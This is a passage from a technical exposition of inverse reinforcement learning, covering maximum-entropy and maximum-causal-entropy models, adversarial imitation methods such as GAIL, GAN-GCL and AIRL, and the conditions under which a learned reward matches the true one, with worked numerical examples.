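Gleave and Toyer show how it can fail in RiskyPath, a small example they simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal by a safe route through an intermediate state, or it can try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a bad state the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100.

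The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, so without discounting a soft-optimal expert takes it with a probability of about 10⁻²². The path model gives the safe route a weight of e¹, or 2.72, the lucky shortcut half of that, 1.36, and the unlucky shortcut almost zero. It therefore predicts that the expert takes the shortcut one time in three and almost never reaches the bad state.

The factor of one half adds log ½, or −0.69, to the exponent. In the model, an agent can therefore secure a lucky outcome by giving up 0.69 in reward, which no real agent can do. Gleave and Toyer add that with a small enough discount factor, the model even makes the shortcut more likely than the safe route, because the safe route's reward comes later. If the agent receives each state's reward on entering that state, this happens when the discount factor is below about 0.31.

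This also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an expert always takes the safe route, and we allow rewards only for the goal and the bad state. Without discounting, the lucky shortcut has half the weight of the safe route whatever those rewards are, so the model cannot give the safe route a probability above two thirds. To fit a cautious expert, we would have to add a reward for passing through the intermediate state, even if the expert doesn't care about that state.

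Snoswell and colleagues call the 2008 derivation heuristic and replace it with a rigorous one. They look for the path distribution that matches the expert's feature counts while staying as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution that the dynamics alone would produce. The solution is exactly the formula above. The derivation is sound, but it searches over all path distributions, including those that no policy could produce because they change the probabilities of chance events such as a coin toss. The formula therefore still treats the agent as able to make favorable chance outcomes more likely.

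They also found that the published algorithms only approximate the model's feature counts. When the dynamics are random, the 2008 algorithm simulates the agent with the real transition probabilities, whereas the path model shifts those probabilities towards good outcomes. Computing the counts exactly improved reward learning in their experiments, but the model still shifts the probabilities in this way.

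### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed the problem by letting each choice depend only on the states and actions so far, because an agent doesn't know how a random event will turn out until after it acts. Their method maximises causal entropy, the sum of the entropies of the agent's choices, each conditioned on that history. The dynamics are a fixed input to the optimisation.

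Comparing the recursions for the value of an action shows the difference. Taking logs in the 2008 algorithm gives the first line, and the 2010 paper derives the second:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In both lines, V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). The first line averages the exponentials of the next states' values, so one excellent outcome can outweigh a disastrous one. In RiskyPath, this gives the shortcut a value of 0.31 and the safe route a value of 1. The second line averages the values themselves, which gives the shortcut a value of −49.5. The two lines are the same when each action has only one possible outcome.

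The second line is also the equation of the soft-optimal expert with a discount factor of 1. The maximum-causal-entropy model is therefore the same as the soft-optimal expert, and everything we know about the rewards compatible with that expert still applies, including that one number per state can be chosen freely.

The 2010 guarantees are also about behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the model minimises the worst-case log-loss over all behaviour that fits the feature counts. Log-loss is a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens. They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. The optimal controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better, but a controller can do this well even if the learned cost is not the true one.

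### Is the path model short-sighted?

Cao and colleagues argue, and Kang repeats, that the path model implicitly treats the expert as myopic. A path's weight is the product of exp(r(s, a)) over its steps. If we match each factor with the expert's action probability at that step, the probability depends only on the immediate reward. This would be right if the soft value were the same in every state, so that the expert had no reason to plan.

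Gleave and Toyer, however, derive the path model from an expert who plans ahead. Take deterministic dynamics, a fixed start, T steps and no discounting. The soft-optimal policy then depends on the time step t, and

log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ)

When we add this up along a path, the intermediate values cancel just as potentials do, leaving the total reward minus V₀(s₀). The path's probability is therefore exp(total reward)/Z, where Z = exp(V₀(s₀)) is the only term that still reflects the expert's planning.

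In a road example from the 2008 paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. A soft-optimal planner does the same. The shared stretch keeps two routes open, so its soft value is log 2 higher than the separate route's, and the planner takes it with probability two thirds, then splits evenly between the two routes. A model that scores each first move only by the best route still available gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each.

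With random dynamics, the cancellation fails because the policy depends on the average value of the possible next states, while the path contains only the state that came next. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues agree that the two models match when transitions are deterministic, and they also analyse the random case. If the fitted reward can vary with time, the path model reproduces the expert's behaviour when that reward equals the soft advantage, up to a constant for each time step. If every action can also lead to every state, no other time-varying reward fits. Apart from the constants, the fitted reward is then unique, but it is only the trivial reward, the log of the policy.

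So the path model describes a planner when the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting, and the criticism that it is myopic is correct when transitions are random. Discounting also makes the path model differ from the planner. In the two-room example with the room reward, an undiscounted path total predicts that the expert presses button 1 with probability 0.82 instead of 0.80. With the button reward it predicts exactly 0.80, because that reward gives both rooms the same soft value. If we discount the total, the predicted probability falls towards 0.5, reaching 0.62 by the eleventh press, while the expert's actual probability stays at 0.80. Gleave and Toyer's derivation allows discounting only by using a "discounted likelihood" that is not a normalised probability.

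### What decides which reward comes out

An algorithm returns a reward even when the data don't determine which one, so the result must also depend on other factors. The first is the choice of features. In the two-room example, causal-entropy fitting returns the room reward if we include only the room feature and the button reward if we include only the button feature.

The taxi study used 22 features, with the same weights for every road. This ruled out most maps of altitudes, because an arbitrary map is not a weighted sum of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Some of the weights were still not unique. Each road segment belongs to one road type and one speed category, so we can add the same reward per mile to every road type and subtract it from every speed category without changing any route's total reward.

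A more flexible reward function rules out fewer explanations of the observed behaviour. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel behaviour research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of congestion, measurement errors and routes the traveller could not take. When the reward is a neural network, its architecture can matter more than the data. Gleave and Toyer point out that some designs force the reward to be positive until an episode ends. In Hopper, a simulated task for a one-legged robot, a fixed positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour, so such a design can appear to succeed whatever it has learned.

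Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also breaks ties, but the motive we then infer for the expert can depend on the units of the features. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimiser that acts much like an l1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. On the two-room line, a very weak l1 penalty selects the button reward, because its weight of 1.386 is smaller than the room reward's 1.540. If we code being in room A as 2 instead of 1, the room reward needs a weight of only 0.770, and the same penalty selects it instead.

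Without a penalty, the result depends on where the optimiser starts. In the two-room example the gradient always lies along the same line, with 0.9 units of room weight for each unit of button weight, so plain gradient ascent never moves along the undetermined direction. If both weights start at zero, it ends with a button premium of 0.77 and a room premium of 0.69. If the room weight starts at 3 instead, the premiums end at −0.73 and 2.35. Both answers reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, but after the electrician swaps the wires, the first predicts that the expert goes to room A with probability 0.46 and the second with probability 0.94.

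Cao and colleagues ran a larger version of this test, with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and dynamics, then started it from six random points. It matched the policy almost perfectly every time but never recovered the true reward.

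## What does an adversarially trained discriminator learn?

Adversarial methods apply the maximum-entropy model to problems too large for the original algorithms, such as controlling a simulated robot with unknown dynamics. They train a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and some then extract a reward from the discriminator. If training succeeds completely and the reward can depend on the action, the extracted reward is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

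### Generative adversarial training

The technique comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014). A generator turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator D(x) estimates the probability that a sample x is real data and not the generator's output. If p is the density of the data and q the density of the generator's samples, the discriminator minimises

L = −E_p[log D(x)] − E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

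and the generator maximises the same quantity.

For a fixed generator, we can find the best D separately for each x. Setting the derivative of −p log D − q log(1 − D) to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The log-odds, log D* − log(1 − D*), equal log p − log q, so an optimal discriminator measures the ratio of the two densities. Suppose the data are the expert's presses in one of our two rooms, where the expert presses button 1 80 percent of the time, and the generator picks each button with equal probability. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for button 1 and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for button 2.

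With the best discriminator, L is largest when q equals p, and D* is 1/2 for every sample. D* can take any value where neither the data nor the generator produces samples. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof of convergence assumes we can adjust the discriminator and generator functions directly at every point. In practice we adjust the parameters of neural networks, so the proof does not apply.

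### Why a path energy needs a sampler

The maximum-entropy path model gives a path τ the probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the learned total reward. To fit R by maximum likelihood, we need Z, the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all feasible paths. With two actions available at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ paths. Dynamic programming can compute the sum in small problems with known dynamics, but if we don't know the dynamics, we cannot list the feasible paths.

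*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates Z by importance sampling. If we can draw paths from some other distribution q and evaluate their density, then

Z = E_q[exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)]

The estimate is very noisy if q rarely produces the paths with the highest rewards. The ideal q is exp(R(τ))/Z, because the ratio then equals Z for every path and a single sample is enough. To bring q close to this, we train it to maximise expected reward plus entropy. The sampler is therefore a policy that approximately solves the forward problem for the current reward. Gleave and Toyer explain that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward can be enough, since the importance weights correct for a sampler that is not yet optimal. The method also mixes demonstrations into the samples, so that q covers the expert's paths early in training.

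### Filling in the policy's density

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is a form of adversarial training. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p/(p + q). When the generator is a policy, though, we can compute q(τ), so the discriminator only has to learn p. Finn and colleagues insert the known q and model p with the path model:

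D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ))

If we write f(τ) for R(τ) − log Z, the discriminator is exp(f(τ))/(exp(f(τ)) + q(τ)). The only change from a standard classifier is that we subtract log q(τ) from the input to the final sigmoid.

The proof has three steps. Let μ be an equal mixture of expert and policy paths, and let μ̃ = ½ exp(R)/Z + ½ q be the model's estimate of its density. Apart from terms that depend on neither R nor Z, the discriminator's loss is

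log Z − E_p[R(τ)] + 2 E_μ[log μ̃(τ)]

First, treat Z as a trainable parameter. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E_μ[exp(R)/μ̃], which is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning. Second, differentiate with respect to the parameters of R. The result is

−E_p[∇R] + E_μ[(exp(R)/Z)/μ̃ × ∇R]

This is the gradient of the path model's negative log-likelihood, with the same estimate of Z. The third step trains the policy to minimise the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which combines two standard generator losses. Substituting D gives log Z − E_q[R] + E_q[log q], so the policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, as the sampler in guided cost learning does.

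The best discriminator of this form has exp(R(τ))/Z = p(τ), whatever policy it is trained against. So R(τ) equals the log-probability of the path τ under the expert, plus a constant, and −R is an energy function for the expert's paths. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, that log-probability is the sum of log π(a | s) over the path, where π is the expert's policy. As with the altitude charges in the taxi example, many different single-step rewards can add up to the same path totals.

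### The discriminator that ends at one half

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) had already used adversarial training to imitate an expert, with an unrestricted discriminator that takes single state-action pairs as input. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes GAIL's training loop, in which the current policy generates trajectories, the discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating them from the expert's, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy to make its behaviour harder to distinguish.

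If adversarial training succeeds, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and action that occurs. Finn and colleagues note that we cannot recover the cost function from this discriminator, and that GAIL discards it and keeps only the policy. In the two-room example, the discriminator's log-odds are then zero for both buttons in both rooms. If we used them as a reward, a soft-optimal agent would press each button half the time, unlike the policy that the discriminator helped to train.

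*Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi et al., 2017) reports the same loss of information in image generators. The generator learns only from the discriminator. If the discriminator still rated some real samples above others once the generator matched the data, the generator would move towards the higher-rated samples and away from the data distribution. It can stay at that distribution only if the discriminator rates all real samples equally.

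Their remedy is a second training signal that cancels the first. The discriminator now assigns each sample a cost c(x), and the two models play

max over c, min over q: E_q[c(x)] − E_p[c(x)] + K(q)

where K is a convex function of the generator's distribution. This is the Lagrangian for minimising K(q) subject to q(x) = p(x) at every point, and the costs c(x) are its multipliers. The reward weights in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning arise in the same way, with one constraint for each feature.

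If K is the negative entropy, setting the derivative to zero gives the cost c(x) = −log p(x) plus a constant wherever the data have positive probability. This is the energy function of the data. If K is half the sum of squared probabilities, the cost is −p(x) plus a constant, and if K is constant, the cost is flat. The form of the recovered function therefore depends on the choice of K. Where the data have zero probability, the cost is undetermined in all three cases.

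Dai and colleagues tested this on three sets of points in the plane. All four of their models generated excellent samples, even when the learned energy was wrong. The two without an entropy term learned flat energies. The other two, which approximated the entropy in different ways, recovered the shape of the density to different degrees. On a mixture of two clusters holding 90 and 10 percent of the data, one of these two wrongly gave the smaller cluster the lower energy.

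Adding an entropy term to an ordinary adversarial network does not make its discriminator learn the data density. Dai and colleagues show that the best discriminator is still a fixed function of p/q, the ratio of the data density to the generator's density, so it carries information about the data density only if the generator fails to match the data. The same argument applies to GAIL, even when its policy objective includes an entropy bonus. Finn and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting log q, the policy's log density, from a learned function f to form the discriminator's logit. Their discriminator also outputs 1/2 once the policy matches the expert, but f then equals log q, so it still carries information about the expert's density.

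### From whole paths to single steps

Finn and colleagues' paper was theoretical. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran what they believe was the first test of the method, which they named GAN-GCL. It performed poorly. With 50 demonstrations on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On Half-Cheetah it scored −671, compared with 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor training signal.

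They therefore applied the same formula to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π is the learner's policy and π_E is the expert's. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). On average, this is the score f plus the entropy bonus.

We can work out what f converges to from the optimal discriminator. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of discounted time that the expert and the learner spend in state s. The expert produces the pair (s, a) with frequency d_E(s)π_E(a | s), and the learner with frequency d_π(s)π(a | s). The best log-odds are the log of the ratio of these frequencies, and the formula for D makes the log-odds f − log π. Equating the two gives

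f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

Once the learner's policy matches the expert's, both spend the same time in each state, so the second term is zero and f = log π_E. For a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, this is the soft advantage. This point is an equilibrium because the discriminator is optimal and the soft-optimal policy for the reward log π_E is π_E itself.

### The button reward again

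log π_E is the compatible reward with v = 0 in Cao and colleagues' theorem. In the two-room example, log π_E equals the button reward minus a constant, and the method returns it even if the expert's true reward is the room reward.

The true reward is then not a solution of the single-step game. Suppose the learner already matches the expert and we set f to the room reward, which is 1.540 in room A for either button. In room A, the discriminator outputs 0.85 for button 1 and 0.96 for button 2. The best output is 0.5 for both, so training moves f away from the true reward. Adding a constant to f cannot prevent this, because the room reward is the same for both buttons while log π_E differs between them. The formula for D forces exp(f) to sum to one over the actions in each state, which settles the ambiguity by convention rather than by evidence about the expert's motives.

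Kang stresses that f contains no new information. Economists have long obtained the same log-probabilities from observed choice frequencies, using a method that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. In the two-room example, they can be estimated by counting the expert's button presses. f also contains no more information than the policy that GAIL returns, since anyone with that policy can take its logarithm. Adversarial training does have a practical advantage over fitting the expert's choices directly, because the learner trains on states that its own mistakes lead to. Small errors in a directly fitted policy can compound until it reaches states unlike any in the demonstrations.

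Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, because its value for each action depends on what was optimal under the original dynamics. In randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, learning a reward that could depend on the action produced a shaped advantage. After they changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on this reward did only slightly better than a random one. Their full method addresses this by splitting f into a reward term and a shaping term.

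### What the score means before training has converged

The result f = log π_E holds only if the learner matches the expert exactly and the discriminator is optimal, which requires the family of functions available for f to contain log π_E. The result also covers only states that the expert visits. At other states, the data do not constrain f, and its values depend on how the neural network extrapolates.

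If the learner does not yet match the expert, the term log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) remains. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) derives an equivalent expression. Even then, an optimal discriminator gives the right differences between actions in the same state. But it also adds a bonus for states that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and this bonus can be mistaken for a preference.

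Suppose each episode starts in room B and the learner still presses the buttons at random. The expert spends 72 percent of its discounted time in room A, and the learner spends 45 percent. The first row of the table shows the resulting score. Each later row shows the score after we fully retrain the policy on the previous row's score and then refit the discriminator. The last row is the end point.

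| Learner's chance of pressing button 1 | Button premium in f | Room premium in f | Chance after retraining on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.386 | 1.145 | 0.92 |
| 0.92 | 1.386 | −0.615 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 1.386 | 0.424 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 (matches expert) | 1.386 | 0 | 0.80 |

The discriminator's unfinished scores reflect the learner's errors, not the expert's preferences. A researcher who read them as preferences might conclude that the expert likes room A if they stopped after the first round, or that it dislikes room A if they stopped after the second. The unfinished scores are not compatible rewards either, because training on them produces 0.92 or 0.70 instead of 0.80.

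The policy still improves overall. Arenz and Neumann prove that, with an optimal discriminator, any policy that scores higher than the current one on f plus entropy also has an occupancy measure closer to the expert's in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This holds even for large updates, whereas ordinary adversarial methods need small ones. Arenz and Neumann therefore argue that Fu and colleagues' method is not really adversarial.

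### Why the single-step version is a surrogate

Apart from a constant, the log-odds for a whole path are a sum of one term per step. The single-step discriminator uses just one of these terms. Kang points out that this differs from calculating the exact probability that an isolated step came from the expert. An exact calculation would have to include every time and every history that could have led to that step. The formula for D contains the learner's probability of choosing the action but not its probability of reaching the state, so f has to include the difference, which is the extra term in the table.

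The shortcut also weakens the link to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues argue that the discriminator's gradient equals the maximum-likelihood gradient whenever the policy is optimal for the current f. Arenz and Neumann show that this argument also requires the policy to match the expert already, so it cannot prove that training will produce that match. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two gradients agree in undiscounted, deterministic problems if f is already the soft advantage for some reward, but they note that nothing guarantees f will meet this condition during training.

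### When the sign of the reward does the work

In tasks where episodes vary in length, such as Hopper, an agent can look competent even if the discriminator has learned nothing. Implementations often treat the reward after an episode ends as zero, so the sign of the reward before then determines whether the agent benefits from continuing.

Of two common choices for the learner's reward, −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative, because the discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1. Suppose D is 1/2 everywhere, the discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends when the agent falls over. With the first reward, the agent receives 0.693 per step, for a discounted total of 6.9 if it never falls and 4.5 if it falls after ten steps, so it learns to stay upright. With the second, the totals are −6.9 and −4.5, so the agent does better by falling.

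When reaching the goal ends the episode, as in leaving a maze, the effects reverse. The negative reward makes the agent hurry to the exit, and the positive one gives it an incentive to stay inside. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this bias in adversarial imitation methods and reported that it helps in some environments and harms in others. A high score on a benchmark whose episodes end early may therefore reflect the choice of formula more than what the discriminator learned from the demonstrations.

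Fu and colleagues' reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but the score f that remains after training is log π_E, which is never positive when the set of actions is finite. An agent that maximises f without the entropy bonus receives a negative reward whenever it takes an action that the expert did not always choose, so it may gain by ending the episode early. Adding a constant to f is harmless in problems that never end, but it changes this incentive when the agent can influence the length of the episode.

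One solution is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in an absorbing state, and to learn a reward for that state too. Gleave and Toyer note that Fu and colleagues' discriminator cannot learn that reward, because it trains only on the steps before the episode ends. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms in environments where every episode has the same length.

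## When does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recover the true reward?

The score learned by a single-step discriminator converges to the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is a poor reward to use in an environment with different dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which splits this score into a reward and a remainder that reflects the original dynamics. This recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the environment connects the states in a particular way, and training reaches its exact optimum. If the true reward depends on the action, AIRL can match the expert perfectly and still return the wrong reward.

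### Splitting the score in two

AIRL keeps the discriminator exp(f)/(exp(f) + π) but builds f from two functions of the state:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows the action, g is the candidate reward, and the other two terms are potential shaping with h as the potential. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy as before. Afterwards the researcher keeps g, discards h, and trains a new policy on g in the changed environment.

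The method depends on g being a function of the state alone. Fu and colleagues also describe a version in which g can depend on the action, but then h can be any function. As Kang points out, setting g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − γh(s′) + h(s) gives the same score for every h. In the two-room example, h = 0 makes g the button reward minus a constant, and setting h to the soft value of the room reward makes g the room reward.

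Fu and colleagues argue that a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics, meaning that it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under any dynamics, only if it is a function of the state alone. This is correct for a reward r′(s, a) if the true reward is state-only. When every action in a state leads to the same next state, a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward chooses all actions equally often, so r′ must give them all the same reward.

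The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but its conclusion about them is too strong. For example, the score g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) depends on s′, but it is just g plus a potential-based shaping term, so it gives the same policy as g under all dynamics.

### Why the split is unique

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward r is state-only, and training has reached its optimum, where f equals the expert's soft advantage. Then for every action and the state s′ it leads to,

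g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the expert's soft value. If we write Δ for h − V, this becomes

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

Neither the left side nor Δ(s) depends on the action, so Δ(s′) must be the same for every state s′ that can follow s.

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. If all states are linked, a condition they call decomposability, Δ has the same value c everywhere. The learned reward is then g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c, which is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the soft value plus a constant.

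Both of our rooms can follow room A, so the condition holds. Since g cannot depend on the button, the potential h must account for all of the expert's preference for button 1. This makes both h and g 1.540 higher in A, so AIRL returns the room reward.

Gleave and Toyer give two simple environments that fail the condition. In one, an agent can only alternate between two states, so no state can lead to both in one step. The other is a grid in which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no chain of links joins the white squares to the black ones.

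A construction from Cao and colleagues shows the ambiguity in the chessboard grid. It adds 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracts 1/γ, or 1.11, from every black one. On any path from a white square, each extra 1 cancels against the discounted −1.11 one step later, so the extras add up to zero. On any path from a black square, they add up to −1.11. The agent's choices affect neither total, so its behaviour stays the same. If the agent is given an action that lets it stay where it is, the two rewards lead to different behaviour, because the agent can now collect the bonus on a white square repeatedly. Adding this action also links all the squares, so new demonstrations would resolve the ambiguity.

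Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, satisfy it.

### The experiments

Fu and colleagues compared a learned reward directly with the true one only in their small random environments. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered it up to a constant. When they drew new transition probabilities, a policy trained on the recovered reward performed optimally, unlike the one trained on the learned action-dependent reward.

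For larger problems, "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" trained a new policy on the learned reward in a changed environment and scored it with the true reward. In one task, a point agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrations went round the left side of a wall, but the test maze required going round the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on the action led the agent back to the old route, which was now blocked.

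In the other task, the demonstrations came from the four-legged ant running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its front legs, so that it needed a different gait. The average scores over five runs were:

| What they used in the changed environment | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL state-only reward, new policy | −43.4 |
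| GAN-GCL reward that can depend on the action, new policy | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

The ant trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while the ants in the other comparisons did not move forwards. This is good evidence that the reward transferred to one new body, but much weaker evidence that AIRL recovered the true reward, because many rewards for forward movement would produce the same crawl. The ant also scored only 41 percent as much as one trained on the true reward, and we cannot tell whether the learned reward was wrong or just harder to optimise.

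In the robot tasks, g was a linear function of the state variables and h was a neural network. A linear g rules out many alternative rewards before training starts, so that choice may explain some of the success. Fu and colleagues found that a reward taken from the end of training is hard to optimise from scratch, because by then the discriminator no longer provides the reward signal that trained earlier policies. To reduce this problem, they also trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations.

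The state-only restriction also lowered AIRL's scores when the environment was the same in training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action and 892 with a state-only reward. On the ordinary ant, the scores were 1,239 and 1,089. These gaps could arise because the expert's true reward depends partly on its actions, or because the restriction makes training harder.

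### When actions have random outcomes

Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL recovers the reward assumes deterministic dynamics. They also state a more general theorem without that assumption. It says that if all states are linked, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy equals the true reward up to a constant. With random outcomes, however, the equation for Δ becomes

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Δ(s′)

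Now only the expected value of Δ has to be the same for every action. Individual next states can have different values of Δ, so the argument from linked states no longer works.

Adding a third room, C, gives a counterexample. From any room, button 1 leads to C, and button 2 leads to A or B with equal probability. All three rooms are linked because one button press can lead from any room to any of the three. If we add 1 to the reward for being in A and subtract 1 from the reward for being in B, the expected value of pressing button 2 stays the same, and so does the expert's behaviour. The difference only shows if button 2 is rewired to lead to A every time.

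Cao and colleagues say the problem arises because the original condition does not state the role of actions precisely. In their counterexample, the environment has only one action, which can lead to any state. All states are linked, but we learn nothing about the expert's reward by watching it, because it has no choices.

They replace the condition with one that is both necessary and sufficient for a state-only reward to be identifiable up to a constant. The new condition is that a function w of the state must be constant if, in each state, its expected value at the next state is the same for every action. Equivalently, if P_a is the matrix of next-state probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state, and a₀ is a fixed reference action, then the only vectors w that satisfy (P_a − P_a₀)w = 0 for every action a are the constant ones.

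To see why, suppose two state-only rewards produce the same policy, and let w be the difference between their soft values. The rewards differ by w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′). If γ > 0, the sum cannot depend on the action, because neither reward does. (If γ = 0, the expert ignores the future, so a state-only reward has no effect on its choices.) If the sum is independent of the action only when w is constant, then the rewards also differ by a constant.

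If some non-constant w has the property, the two rewards differ by more than a constant. Their difference is at least (1 − γ) max w in the state where w is largest, and at most (1 − γ) min w in the state where w is smallest. In the three-room example, w is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in C.

A corollary gives an easier test. When every state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states, the reward is identifiable if and only if all states are linked. Deterministic environments always meet the condition on actions. Our two rooms would still meet it if each button sometimes led to the wrong room, as long as the two buttons had different odds. The three-room example fails it because two buttons give only two sets of probabilities for three possible rooms.

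The corollary is stricter than necessary. Suppose that in Fu and colleagues' random environments every action could lead to any of the 16 states. Four actions would then be too few for the corollary to apply. But the exact condition compares three actions with the reference action in each state, which gives 48 equations for the 16 values of w. With randomly drawn probabilities, almost certainly only a constant w satisfies them all, so the reward would be identifiable even though neither the corollary nor the deterministic proof covers this case.

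### A score that cannot fit the expert

Even when the reward is identifiable, AIRL may fail to recover it if transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer prove their AIRL theorems only for deterministic dynamics. They note that under random dynamics, the score depends on which state followed, while the expert's soft advantage depends on the action. If two actions can lead to the same next state, the score may be unable to match both advantages.

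Suppose each button in the two-room example leads to the wrong room one time in ten, and the expert cares only about the room. For the expert to press button 1 with probability 0.8, room A's premium must now be 1.925, because pressing button 1 instead of button 2 raises the chance of reaching A by only 0.8. When the expert ends up in room B, it has pressed button 1 in 31 percent of cases and button 2 in the other 69 percent. The discriminator needs a score of −0.223 for button 1 and −1.609 for button 2, but AIRL gives moving to B the same score whichever button was pressed.

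When the learner already matches the expert, the compromise that minimises the discriminator's loss gives scores of −0.256 for moving to A and −1.201 for moving to B, which imply a room premium of 1.05 instead of 1.925. A policy trained on this reward presses button 1 with probability 0.68, so training moves the learner away from the correct policy. The proof starts from an exact match with the expert's advantage, which does not exist here.

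A 2024 method by Zhan, Wu and co-authors, which Kang discusses, replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics:

f(s, a) = g(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This dynamics-aware shaping solves the problem with the noisy buttons. The scores of the two buttons now differ by 0.9 × 0.8 × (h(A) − h(B)), which must equal 1.386, and g has the correct room premium of 1.925. The result is only as accurate as the model of the dynamics. Kang also stresses that the shaping does not make an unidentifiable reward identifiable. In the three-room example, we can still raise the reward for A and lower the reward for B by the same amount without changing either button's score.

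### Unvisited states and unfinished training

Kang's lecture note lists four conditions that the recovery proof needs: the true and learned rewards must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, the observed transitions must link and cover all the states, and training must reach the exact optimum. Kang shows that the ambiguity in the reward can return if any one of these conditions fails.

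Coverage means that every state must occur both before and after some transition. Suppose each episode starts in a lobby that leads to our two rooms, and the expert can never return there. Then h(lobby) appears only in the scores for leaving the lobby, where it is subtracted from g(lobby). We can raise both by the same amount without changing any score, so the reward for the lobby is undetermined. This is harmless unless the environment changes so that the agent can return to the lobby.

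The fourth restriction is that AIRL must converge to a global optimum, which Gleave and Toyer note is not guaranteed. If training stops early, g includes the score's bonus for states that the learner visits too rarely. In the earlier calculation, where the learner started by pressing buttons at random, the correct room premium is 1.54, but stopping after the first round would give 2.69 and stopping after the second would give 0.93.

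### Changing the training algorithm

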